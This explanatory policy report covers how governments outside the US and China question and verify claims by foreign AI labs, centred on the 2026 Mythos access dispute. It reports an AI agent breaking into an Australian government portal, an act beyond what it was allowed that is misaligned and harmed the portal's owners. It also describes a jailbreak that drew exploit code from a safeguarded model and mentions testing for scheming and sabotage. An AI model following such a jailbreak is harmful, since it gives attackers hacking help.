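# How foreign governments can question and verify what AI labs in other countries claim

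## What foreign governments need to know, and what makes an answer credible

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that develop them, called AI labs, are mostly in the United States, with the rest mainly in China. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on AI, these two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and account for all fifty top-ranked models. Almost every other state gets access to the models through cloud services and programming interfaces, on terms that a foreign company sets and a foreign government can change.

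An AI model can create risks in countries where its developer has no presence. A model that can find flaws in common software matters to every country whose hospitals and banks run that software, even if nobody there has an account with the lab. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives another case. Developers largely determine whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children when they choose its training data and tune its safety behaviour, but a user can generate the material anywhere the model is available. Governments far from the lab therefore have to make decisions using facts that are held mostly by a company abroad. For example, a central bank has to judge how fast banks must patch their systems, and a health ministry has to judge whether to let a model be used with patient records.

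### Host states and non-host states

A lab's host state is the state with direct legal power over it, usually where it has its headquarters. Any other state that the lab's models affect is a non-host state. The difference matters when a government wants information about a safety incident. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent safety incidents, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. American courts can enforce such a demand. A regulator in a country where the lab has no staff or assets can make the same demand, but has no court that can enforce it against the lab.

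Two British cases, neither about AI labs, suggest that a regulator has more power over foreign companies that do a lot of business in its country. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, demanded content moderation data from Meta, TikTok and X, which all do a lot of business in Britain, under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover. The companies objected that the demands were disproportionate, but London's High Court dismissed their challenge in October 2026, according to *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (The Straits Times, 2026). The American message board 4chan, which does not do much business in Britain, told a US court that it had "no presence, infrastructure, or operations abroad". The court remarked that, if so, Ofcom would probably have to enforce any penalty in the United States, where 4chan could call on the protection of American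 courts. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Ofcom's chief executive telling a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts get in the way, there comes a point where "we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and his title overstates a remark about collecting fines, but Ofcom's ability to collect them abroad is limited.

A typical AI lab is more exposed to foreign regulators than 4chan but less exposed than Meta. It has paying customers in many countries and often offices there, so a foreign regulator can threaten its sales. But the model, the training records and most of the people who understand them are in the lab's home country, where foreign inspectors have no right to enter its premises.

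Few states without a frontier AI developer have put their demands into law. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty such jurisdictions and found that only 22 percent of the provisions they recorded are in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act give its AI Office power to request documents and evaluate models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, contrasts those published powers with American arrangements for early access to new models, which depend on a classified threshold.

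### Four kinds of claim

Governments usually learn about a foreign model through claims made by the lab. Sorting these claims by subject helps because evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

Capability claims concern what a model can do. Anthropic claimed in 2026 that Mythos, its restricted model with strong hacking ability, could find and exploit undiscovered flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser" when a user directed it to. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) discusses this claim alongside a public evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had access to Mythos and measured its performance in simulated cyberattacks. Success in a simulation makes the broader claim more plausible, but it doesn't show how many new flaws Mythos can find in real browsers. A lab can also have reasons to exaggerate. RUSI notes that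 some observers saw the release of Mythos as a publicity stunt, and a government that believes an inflated claim will spend money on the wrong defences.

Safeguard claims concern how well a lab's protections work: the model's trained refusals, the filters around it, and the checks on who may use it. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed over a suspected jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. This disagreement was one of the grounds for a US order suspending foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Safeguard claims are hard to confirm because a thousand attacks can fail before a more skilled attacker succeeds and disproves the claim that nobody can get round a filter. An answer may also be out of date within a week if the lab changes the filter.

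Incident claims are about what happened on a particular occasion. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model working on a long task by itself, broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August and wrote to the agency responsible on 10 September. It said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Australia could check some of this by itself because the server was its own, and within five days its staff had confirmed the vulnerability. It could not independently check the lab's records of what the agent did and of who at OpenAI knew about it in August.

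Commitment claims concern whether a lab kept its word. A lab might promise, for example, not to release any model until it passes a set of internal tests, a rule known as a release gate. Checking whether the lab followed the rule requires decision records, test logs and interviews with staff, because testing the finished model reveals almost nothing about this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI labs, gives an example of what an auditor with such access might report, which is that the audit team reproduced the company's own evaluations and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

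### Querying and verifying

Querying means asking a lab or its host state a question and receiving an answer. Verifying means obtaining evidence for or against a claim without relying on the claimant's word. Australia's exchange with OpenAI involved both. The company answered with a statement about patient records, and the agency verified part of that statement by examining its server.

Verification normally requires the other side's cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the case of two rival governments. In many of the methods it covers, the monitored party makes a claim about its AI activities and gives the other party enough access to confirm it. Inspectors might count the chips in a data centre, or re-run a computation to check that it happened as stated. Some of these methods require the monitored party to take part but don't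 assume that it tells the truth. A query is often the first step of verification because it elicits a statement precise enough to check.

Brundage and colleagues explain why neither insiders nor outsiders can supply a credible answer alone. A company's staff have access but also a conflict of interest, while outside assessors may be free of that conflict but often cannot see enough to judge the risk. The paper proposes giving independent auditors deep access, with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system through its programming interface and take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they spend some months and draw mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. The third level adds years of continuous monitoring and catches most concealment. The highest aims to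 expose even a well-funded effort to cheat. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the top two levels not yet feasible, so a determined liar could defeat even the best audit then available to a foreign government.

### Who holds the information

Six sorts of organisation matter most to a non-host state.

- Labs have the models, the logs and the staff who can interpret them.
- Host states can compel a lab to produce documents, and can also restrict what it shows to foreigners.
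- AI security institutes, which some countries call AI safety institutes, are government bodies that test advanced models.
- CERTs, or computer emergency response teams, receive and pass on reports of software vulnerabilities and attacks.
- Financial authorities, such as central banks and bank supervisors, oversee firms that an AI-assisted attack could bring down, and those of the G20 economies meet in the Financial Stability Board.
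- Outside assessors are companies and non-profits that examine a lab's models or practices, often under a contract whose terms the public rarely sees.

### Four questions about a channel

A channel is any route, regular or improvised, by which information about a model reaches a government. A government can judge how useful a channel is by asking four questions.

When only the lab can start an exchange, a government has to wait until the lab chooses to disclose. In the Medicare case, Australia could hardly have asked about a breach it did not know of, and OpenAI told it 83 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later complained that the company had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

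News reports use "access" to mean very different things. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board about Mythos, while the UK institute ran the model itself. A briefing contains only what the lab chooses to include. Testers who can run the model can try things the lab did not think of or did not want tried. Each kind of access also suits some claims better than others. A test score is evidence about capability, but it doesn't show whether the lab broke a promise.

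A foreign government needs to know who can stop it from testing a model. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release because labs voluntarily let it. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Anthropic had already withheld one, Mythos 5.1. A request was apparently enough to block access. Although one press description calls the institute the best-funded body of its kind in the world, Britain had no legal right to insist on testing the model.

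The credibility of an answer depends partly on what the one giving it stands to lose if it is false. That depends on the penalty, the chance that somebody finds out, and whether anyone can enforce the penalty. Ofcom can threaten to fine Meta a share of its turnover, but the same threat means little to 4chan. A lab that misleads a foreign ministry in a voluntary briefing may face only embarrassment and some lost trust, if the truth emerges at all. To strengthen the consequences, Australia's government announced plans for a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties" after the Medicare breach, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported.

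### How far an answer should move a regulator

A small calculation shows why the source of an answer matters so much. The example is illustrative and its numbers are invented.

A regulator in a non-host state thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. The lab says the model is safe. How much this should reassure the regulator depends on how often labs would call a dangerous model safe. Suppose labs call 95% of safe models safe and are overcautious about the rest. Suppose they also call 60% of dangerous models safe, sometimes because their tests missed the danger and sometimes because they chose not to disclose it.

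Now picture 1,000 models, all of which look to the regulator exactly like this one. At a 30% chance, 300 are dangerous and 700 are safe. Labs will say "safe" about 180 of the dangerous ones (60% of 300) and 665 of the safe ones (95% of 700), which makes 845 reassuring statements. Of those 845 models, 180 are dangerous, or about 21%. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence:

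P(dangerous | lab says safe) = (0.60 × 0.30) / (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.18 / 0.845 ≈ 0.21

The regulator started at 30% and has moved nine points.

Suppose instead that the regulator has the result of an independent test, which passes 95% of safe models and only 20% of dangerous ones. It passes 665 safe models, as before, but only 60 dangerous ones, so about 8% of the 725 models that pass are dangerous.

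| | All models | Lab says "safe" | Test gives a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 300 | 180 | 60 |
| Safe | 700 | 665 | 665 |
| Total | 1,000 | 845 | 725 |
| Share dangerous | 30% | 21% | 8% |

The lab's word and the test give the same results for safe models, so the gap between 21% and 8% comes entirely from the dangerous ones. In every thousand models, the test catches 120 dangerous ones that a regulator would have let through on the lab's word. In that sense, the gap measures how much more a regulator can safely conclude from verification than from the lab's assurance.

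The value of the extra certainty depends on the decision. If the regulator would let hospitals use a model only when the chance of danger is below 10%, the lab's statement would not be enough for approval, but a passed test would. If the limit were 25%, the statement alone would be enough, and the test would change the decision only when a model failed it. About 87% of the models that fail are dangerous (240 of 275).

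The result depends mostly on the 60% figure. If labs called every model safe, their claims would carry no information and the regulator's estimate would stay at 30%. If heavy penalties and a good chance of exposure pushed the 60% down to 20%, a lab's claim would be exactly as informative as the test. Deterring false answers is therefore a partial substitute for checking them, though penalties do nothing about dangers that the lab itself has overlooked.

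The test's 20% can vary, as can the lab's 60%. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit at their lowest level can miss abilities that take skill to draw out of a model, as well as anything the company deliberately hides. If weak access let the test pass 40% of dangerous models, a regulator who saw a pass would put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 15%, slightly more than halfway back to the 21% it would estimate from the lab's assurance alone. They roughly estimate that an audit at that level costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that the next level up might cost $1 million or more.

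## How governments outside the United States sought access to Mythos in 2026

In 2026 the European Union had a lab's description of a dangerous model and spent five months trying to run its own test. Anthropic announced the model, Mythos, on 7 April. On 10 September the European Commission, the EU's executive, confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing a version of it. During those months, Anthropic chose who got access, the White House reportedly objected to some of its choices, and US export controls barred all foreigners from the two newest models for 18 days in June.

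### April and May: information without access

Anthropic did not put the first version, Mythos Preview, on general sale. It gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, all American: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; Apple; Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. According to TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States to get it that spring.

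By 17 April the Commission was questioning Anthropic about Mythos, a model that nobody in the EU could buy. It based its questions on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic had signed. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the code required Anthropic to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. Six weeks later Regnier said the EU had received "extensive information" on the risks. But The Star's *EU girds for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the negotiations over access as weeks old and without a breakthrough. Without access, the Commission still could not verify what Anthropic had told it.

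OpenAI moved faster, sharing its own cybersecurity model, a variant of GPT-5.5, with EU authorities in early May (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). At about the same time, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA staff, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Access to OpenAI's model could show European officials roughly what such systems do, but it gave them little evidence about whether Anthropic's claims for Mythos were true.

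Anthropic reportedly told the Commission that the decision was not the company's alone. Accounts differ on how much say Washington had. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic treated clearance from Washington as a precondition for giving any foreign government access. Particle's *EU Escalates Push for Access to Anthropic's Cyber‑Capable Mythos* mentions only "consultation", which would leave the company free to go ahead over an objection. What reportedly happened looks more like a veto. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations to the programme, and Bloomberg reported that Washington had blocked at least some attempts to widen it. No export licence was required at that stage, so Washington's influence seems to have rested on Anthropic's willingness to defer to it. When the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement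 in June, the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026), called the department's claim of jurisdiction over an AI model "novel".

At the end of May, Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press Anthropic for access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) dates the visit to 28 May, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* dates the meeting to 29 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

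### 2 June: an executive order and a wider Glasswing

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, after postponing a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

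The order also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the US government whether a model still in development counts as covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and choose those partners together with the government. Under the order, none of this may be read as a mandatory licence. The order contains no provision for allied governments, so a foreign agency that wants early access depends on the company and the US government both choosing it as a trusted partner.

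On the same day, Anthropic announced about 150 new Glasswing members in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes them as mostly providers of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and healthcare, and suppliers of software that many others rely on. The company estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic did not name them, but a spokesperson told Reuters (Dastin, 2026) that they included government organisations. A person familiar with the matter gave the Financial Times a list of fourteen countries, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces. Eight are European (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

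A company's membership does not give its government access to Mythos. A German utility can use the model to scan its own code, but the German government learns about the model only if the utility shares what it saw or if one of the unnamed government members is German. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using Mythos, so the announcement does not show how many were using it ten days later.

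### 12 June: the export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including filters that block requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real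 time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence. Other governments could read the terms only because Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Britain, whose AI institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Commission opened its own talks with the White House.

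The shutdown did not cover the older Mythos Preview, which Lutnick's letter did not name. The security firm Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco both confirmed that they still had access to it (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*).

### How the order was reversed

News reports date the reversal from 26 June to 1 July because they describe different steps. Lutnick's letters and Anthropic's announcements show the order of those steps.

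| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general release | With a small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Cleared for a list of US organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls withdrawn | Export controls withdrawn |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Back for approved US organisations only |
| 10 September | On general release | Commission confirms that ENISA is testing it |

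*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the 26 June list of organisations allowed to use Mythos covered more than 100 US companies and government agencies. Lutnick also let their foreign employees use the model but reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls altogether.

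At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised US agencies expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. Foreign governments got no equivalent promise. Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners at home and abroad access to Mythos 5.

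### Whether ENISA had access in June

Published accounts conflict on whether ENISA had working access to Mythos before the 12 June cutoff or had only been promised it. The Next Web lists ENISA among the European bodies that the order cut off without notice, but the same article says the agency was still negotiating access a few days earlier. A summary of Constantin's report also says that ENISA was cut off. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that the EU negotiated an agreement in early June giving ENISA access to Mythos 5.

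The EU's own officials described something less. On 1 June, Regnier welcomed progress on "potential future access" (Reuters, 2026). At about the same time, an ENISA official said the agency had no active access, and an ENISA source told Agence Europe that even the offer was not yet confirmed (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). The two sides still had to agree how ENISA would keep the model secure. According to the Financial Times' *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*, they also had to agree how much of the EU's own systems Anthropic could see while European staff used the model. On 18 June, six days after the export order, ENISA was due to meet Anthropic to discuss access, which The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* still described as an offer.

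ENISA therefore most likely had an offer but no working access in June. It could have had a connection for a few days before the order, but the Commission, ENISA and Anthropic have reported none. The first official confirmation of access came on 10 September, when Regnier said that ENISA "has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is now testing it" (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have, according to Techzine.

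The export order can explain only part of the delay. About 100 days passed between Anthropic's offer and the Commission's confirmation, and the order was in force for 18 of them. Nobody needed a licence after 30 June, but the confirmation took another 72 days. The security terms, Washington's informal approval and Anthropic's own priorities may each have taken up some of that time, but no public source shows how much.

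### The American case for restriction

European politicians mostly read the June order as proof that Washington could cut off their access. The security reasons for the order deserve serious consideration, and some would persuade an ally.

A tool that finds flaws is most dangerous after a flaw is found and before the fix is installed. Mythos made finding flaws much faster, but people still needed time to fix them. By 2 June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. While that backlog lasts, each additional organisation with the model adds to the risk that a spy or a careless employee could leak access to it. An administration official told Curi that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks. European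 hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, so a leak would hurt them too. Anthropic had followed the same reasoning in April when it kept Mythos from the public.

The jailbreak made the problem more urgent. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to the White House adviser David Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already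 used the technique, though the basis for that suspicion was unclear. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, reports that Lutnick's letter cited the danger that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would exploit the models. Officials who believed even part of this had good reason to act before anyone had finished testing.

Anthropic replied that the technique had unlocked nothing special. When it tested other models on the same material, many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. If the result holds, this particular jailbreak was a weak reason for a worldwide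 shutdown. The wider worry remains, because Anthropic also concedes that someone will probably find a way to bypass all of a model's safeguards.

The weakest part of the American case is the order's breadth. The export regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreigner. The Harvard Law Review essay also casts doubt on whether sending prompts to a model counts as an export, since the user never receives the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision had gone through no interagency review and that none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Lutnick's list of approved organisations, issued two weeks after the order, showed that a selective rule was possible. He could have included allied cybersecurity agencies, and the initial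 emergency does not explain why he left them off.

The jailbreak mattered because anybody could open a Fable account, whereas ENISA was a single agency that Anthropic had already chosen and was working out security terms with. However, ENISA was to receive a model with fewer safeguards, so anyone who broke into its systems would gain more than a Fable user could. That is a good argument for placing strict conditions on ENISA, but not for treating it like an unknown customer.

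### Three kinds of dependence

European governments depended on Anthropic to decide which organisations could use Mythos, when and on what terms. The company published no procedure by which a foreign government could apply, and it could decline a parliamentary invitation without consequences beyond some bad press. The Commission had to negotiate with the company whose claims it wanted to check, over terms that might give that company information about European systems. OpenAI's offer in May helped a little, because the Commission could cite it to Anthropic as an example. In October Anthropic opened a programme through which security teams can apply for three levels of access, including access to Mythos 5.1. The application process makes access more predictable, although Anthropic still decides who gets it.

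Foreign governments also depended on the US government's permission, both before and after the export order. In the spring, Anthropic reportedly waited for US approval even though the law did not require it. In June, approval became a legal requirement for 18 days. In July, after the controls had ended, an Anthropic representative told members of the European Parliament that the company was working with the US government on a "sustainable framework" for customers and governments abroad, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. Adding a second American supplier does not reduce this dependence much. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's list, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the US government, at the administration's request, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

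Tests are also less useful when permission to run them can be withdrawn overnight. If ENISA had been halfway through an evaluation on 12 June, it would have had only partial results, and it could not have repeated a surprising one or checked whether the new filter Anthropic added later that month worked. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such unpredictability hinders international cooperation on AI risks, including sharing information about them.

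Governments still depended on Anthropic for both the warning and the defence. The company said Mythos could break into almost any system, and it also controlled the tool best suited to finding the holes first. Once a partner's free credits ran out, Mythos Preview would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, a token being a fragment of a word. A company selling such a tool gains when customers believe the danger is large. By 1 June Reuters was writing that some of the early fears about Mythos "now seem overstated", and a government without access had few ways to judge who was right.

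Anthropic published details of flaws it said Mythos had found and that maintainers had already repaired, including one that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Outside programmers can examine those flaws without access to Mythos. For flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its descriptions. A hash is a short code computed from a text that changes if the text does. When Anthropic releases a full description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the same text in April. A match shows that Anthropic knew of the flaw by then, but not whether Mythos found it unaided or how many attempts it took.

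Some of Glasswing's protection also reached other countries. When Apple or the Linux developers repair a flaw that Mythos found, users in Lisbon get the same update as users in Chicago. Exclusion from Glasswing does the most harm where a country runs software that no member maintains, such as a national tax system or a regional hospital's records system. The government has been warned about the risk to that software but has no means of acting on the warning. It may not even know how serious the risk is, because finding out requires running Mythos on the code.

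### How far the case generalises

This single case shows that the US government can cut off foreign access to an American model within hours, even for allies, and that it was willing to do so in June 2026. It also shows that a foreign agency can eventually get access. ENISA did, and there is no public sign that the EU used its legal powers to compel it.

The Mythos episode is much weaker evidence about what usually happens. Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and a government might object less to foreigners testing a model for bias or medical errors. Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk in March. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the export order, and the limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that the administration's caution extended beyond Anthropic. But one episode is not enough to show whether the order came from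 a general policy or from the dispute. The EU is also a market of some 450 million people with its own AI law, so a smaller country that asked the same questions in April might have received less information and might still be waiting.

This case is not evidence about Chinese labs, whose government has different tools and different reasons to use them. It is also unclear what the EU would have learned by testing Mythos in April, when the results would have been most useful for deciding how fast to patch. ENISA started work on Mythos 5 three months after the first partners received it, and by then Anthropic had already moved on to the next version.

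## What labs disclose, and the outside assessors who check it

While the European Commission was negotiating for access to Mythos, any government could read what Anthropic had published about the model. Public documents are the one source of information that a lab or its host state cannot easily withhold only from foreigners. But the lab decides what goes into them. To find out what it left out, governments mostly have to rely on outside assessors who work inside the lab with its agreement.

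### What any government can read

A system card is the report a lab publishes with a new model, describing its tests for dangerous abilities, the results and the safeguards it added. Most of what a government finds there is therefore claims about capabilities and safeguards. Outsiders run some of the tests. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British government institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It gave outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. For GPT-5, OpenAI said, outside teams used their own methods to test for deception, hacking ability and planning laboratory work, among other things. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a similar assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, covering strategic deception and sabotage, for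 the model's system card in July 2026.

A safety framework is a company's policy for handling catastrophic risks from its models. The best frameworks use if-then rules. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the lab must bring its safeguards up to a certain strength or pause. These rules are commitment claims, and a government can hold a lab to them only if they are precise.

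The third public source is a questionnaire run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' accounts of how they apply the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Every company gets the same questions, which makes it easier to compare what labs say about handling incidents, for example. Companies take part voluntarily and answer in their own words. The questions are about a company's general practices, so a health ministry will learn more about the model in its hospitals from that model's system card.

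### How researchers have scored the promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. One of the researchers had co-written the proposal that the criteria came from, and the low scores partly reflect how demanding those criteria are. But the researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Most of these companies could therefore promise much more by adopting practices already in other companies' frameworks.

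For a foreign regulator, the wording matters more than the total score. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and a regulator can't show that a lab broke a promise to consider something. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Several also measure risk relative to their competitors, which would let all of them lower their standards together.

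Labs can also rewrite their own commitments. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that weakened earlier ones without a clear justification. Without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wants labs to honour a threshold even when they think crossing it "should not count". He accepts that a lab may loosen a rule on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a release is pending. A foreign government that planned around the old rule may hear of the change only when the lab publishes the new version.

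Stelling and colleagues scored companies' documents, but a company may do more or less than its documents promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to score what companies did. They split the eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the White House from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched each company's public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had done what it promised. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17% and eleven companies scoring zero.

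One of the eight commitments was to share information about risks with other companies and with governments. Wang and colleagues gave it four indicators, one of them specifically for governments. A company earned that point if its own publications showed that it shared such information, so a lab that briefed officials in secret and published nothing would score zero. The researchers acknowledge that a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. The indicator also doesn't distinguish between governments, so a lab could earn the point by briefing only the US government. Even a perfect score would therefore give Brazil's government little reason to expect a briefing.

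The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that they have been met, and that companies report publicly on what they did, perhaps six months later.

### How a true statement can mislead

In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, read a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in that version that its central estimate was just below two and that the real figure was plausibly above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

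The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess. In the private version, the company said this guess was more likely too high than too low. But someone who read only the public version could have taken two as the maximum, when Anthropic thought the true figure might be higher.

A lab can mislead much more by choosing which tests to report. Suppose again that a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model passes any given test 50% of the time, a safe one passes 95% of the time, and the results are independent. The lab publishes three passes.

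If the lab had named those three tests beforehand, a dangerous model would have had a one in eight chance of passing them all, and the regulator's estimate should fall from 30% to about 6%. If the lab instead ran six tests and published three that the model passed, the estimate should fall only to about 22%, because a dangerous model would pass at least three about 66% of the time and a safe one almost always would. The lab could publish identical pages in both cases, and every sentence could be true.

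When a safety framework is vague, the lab's system cards are less informative too, because the lab hasn't committed in advance to the tests that count.

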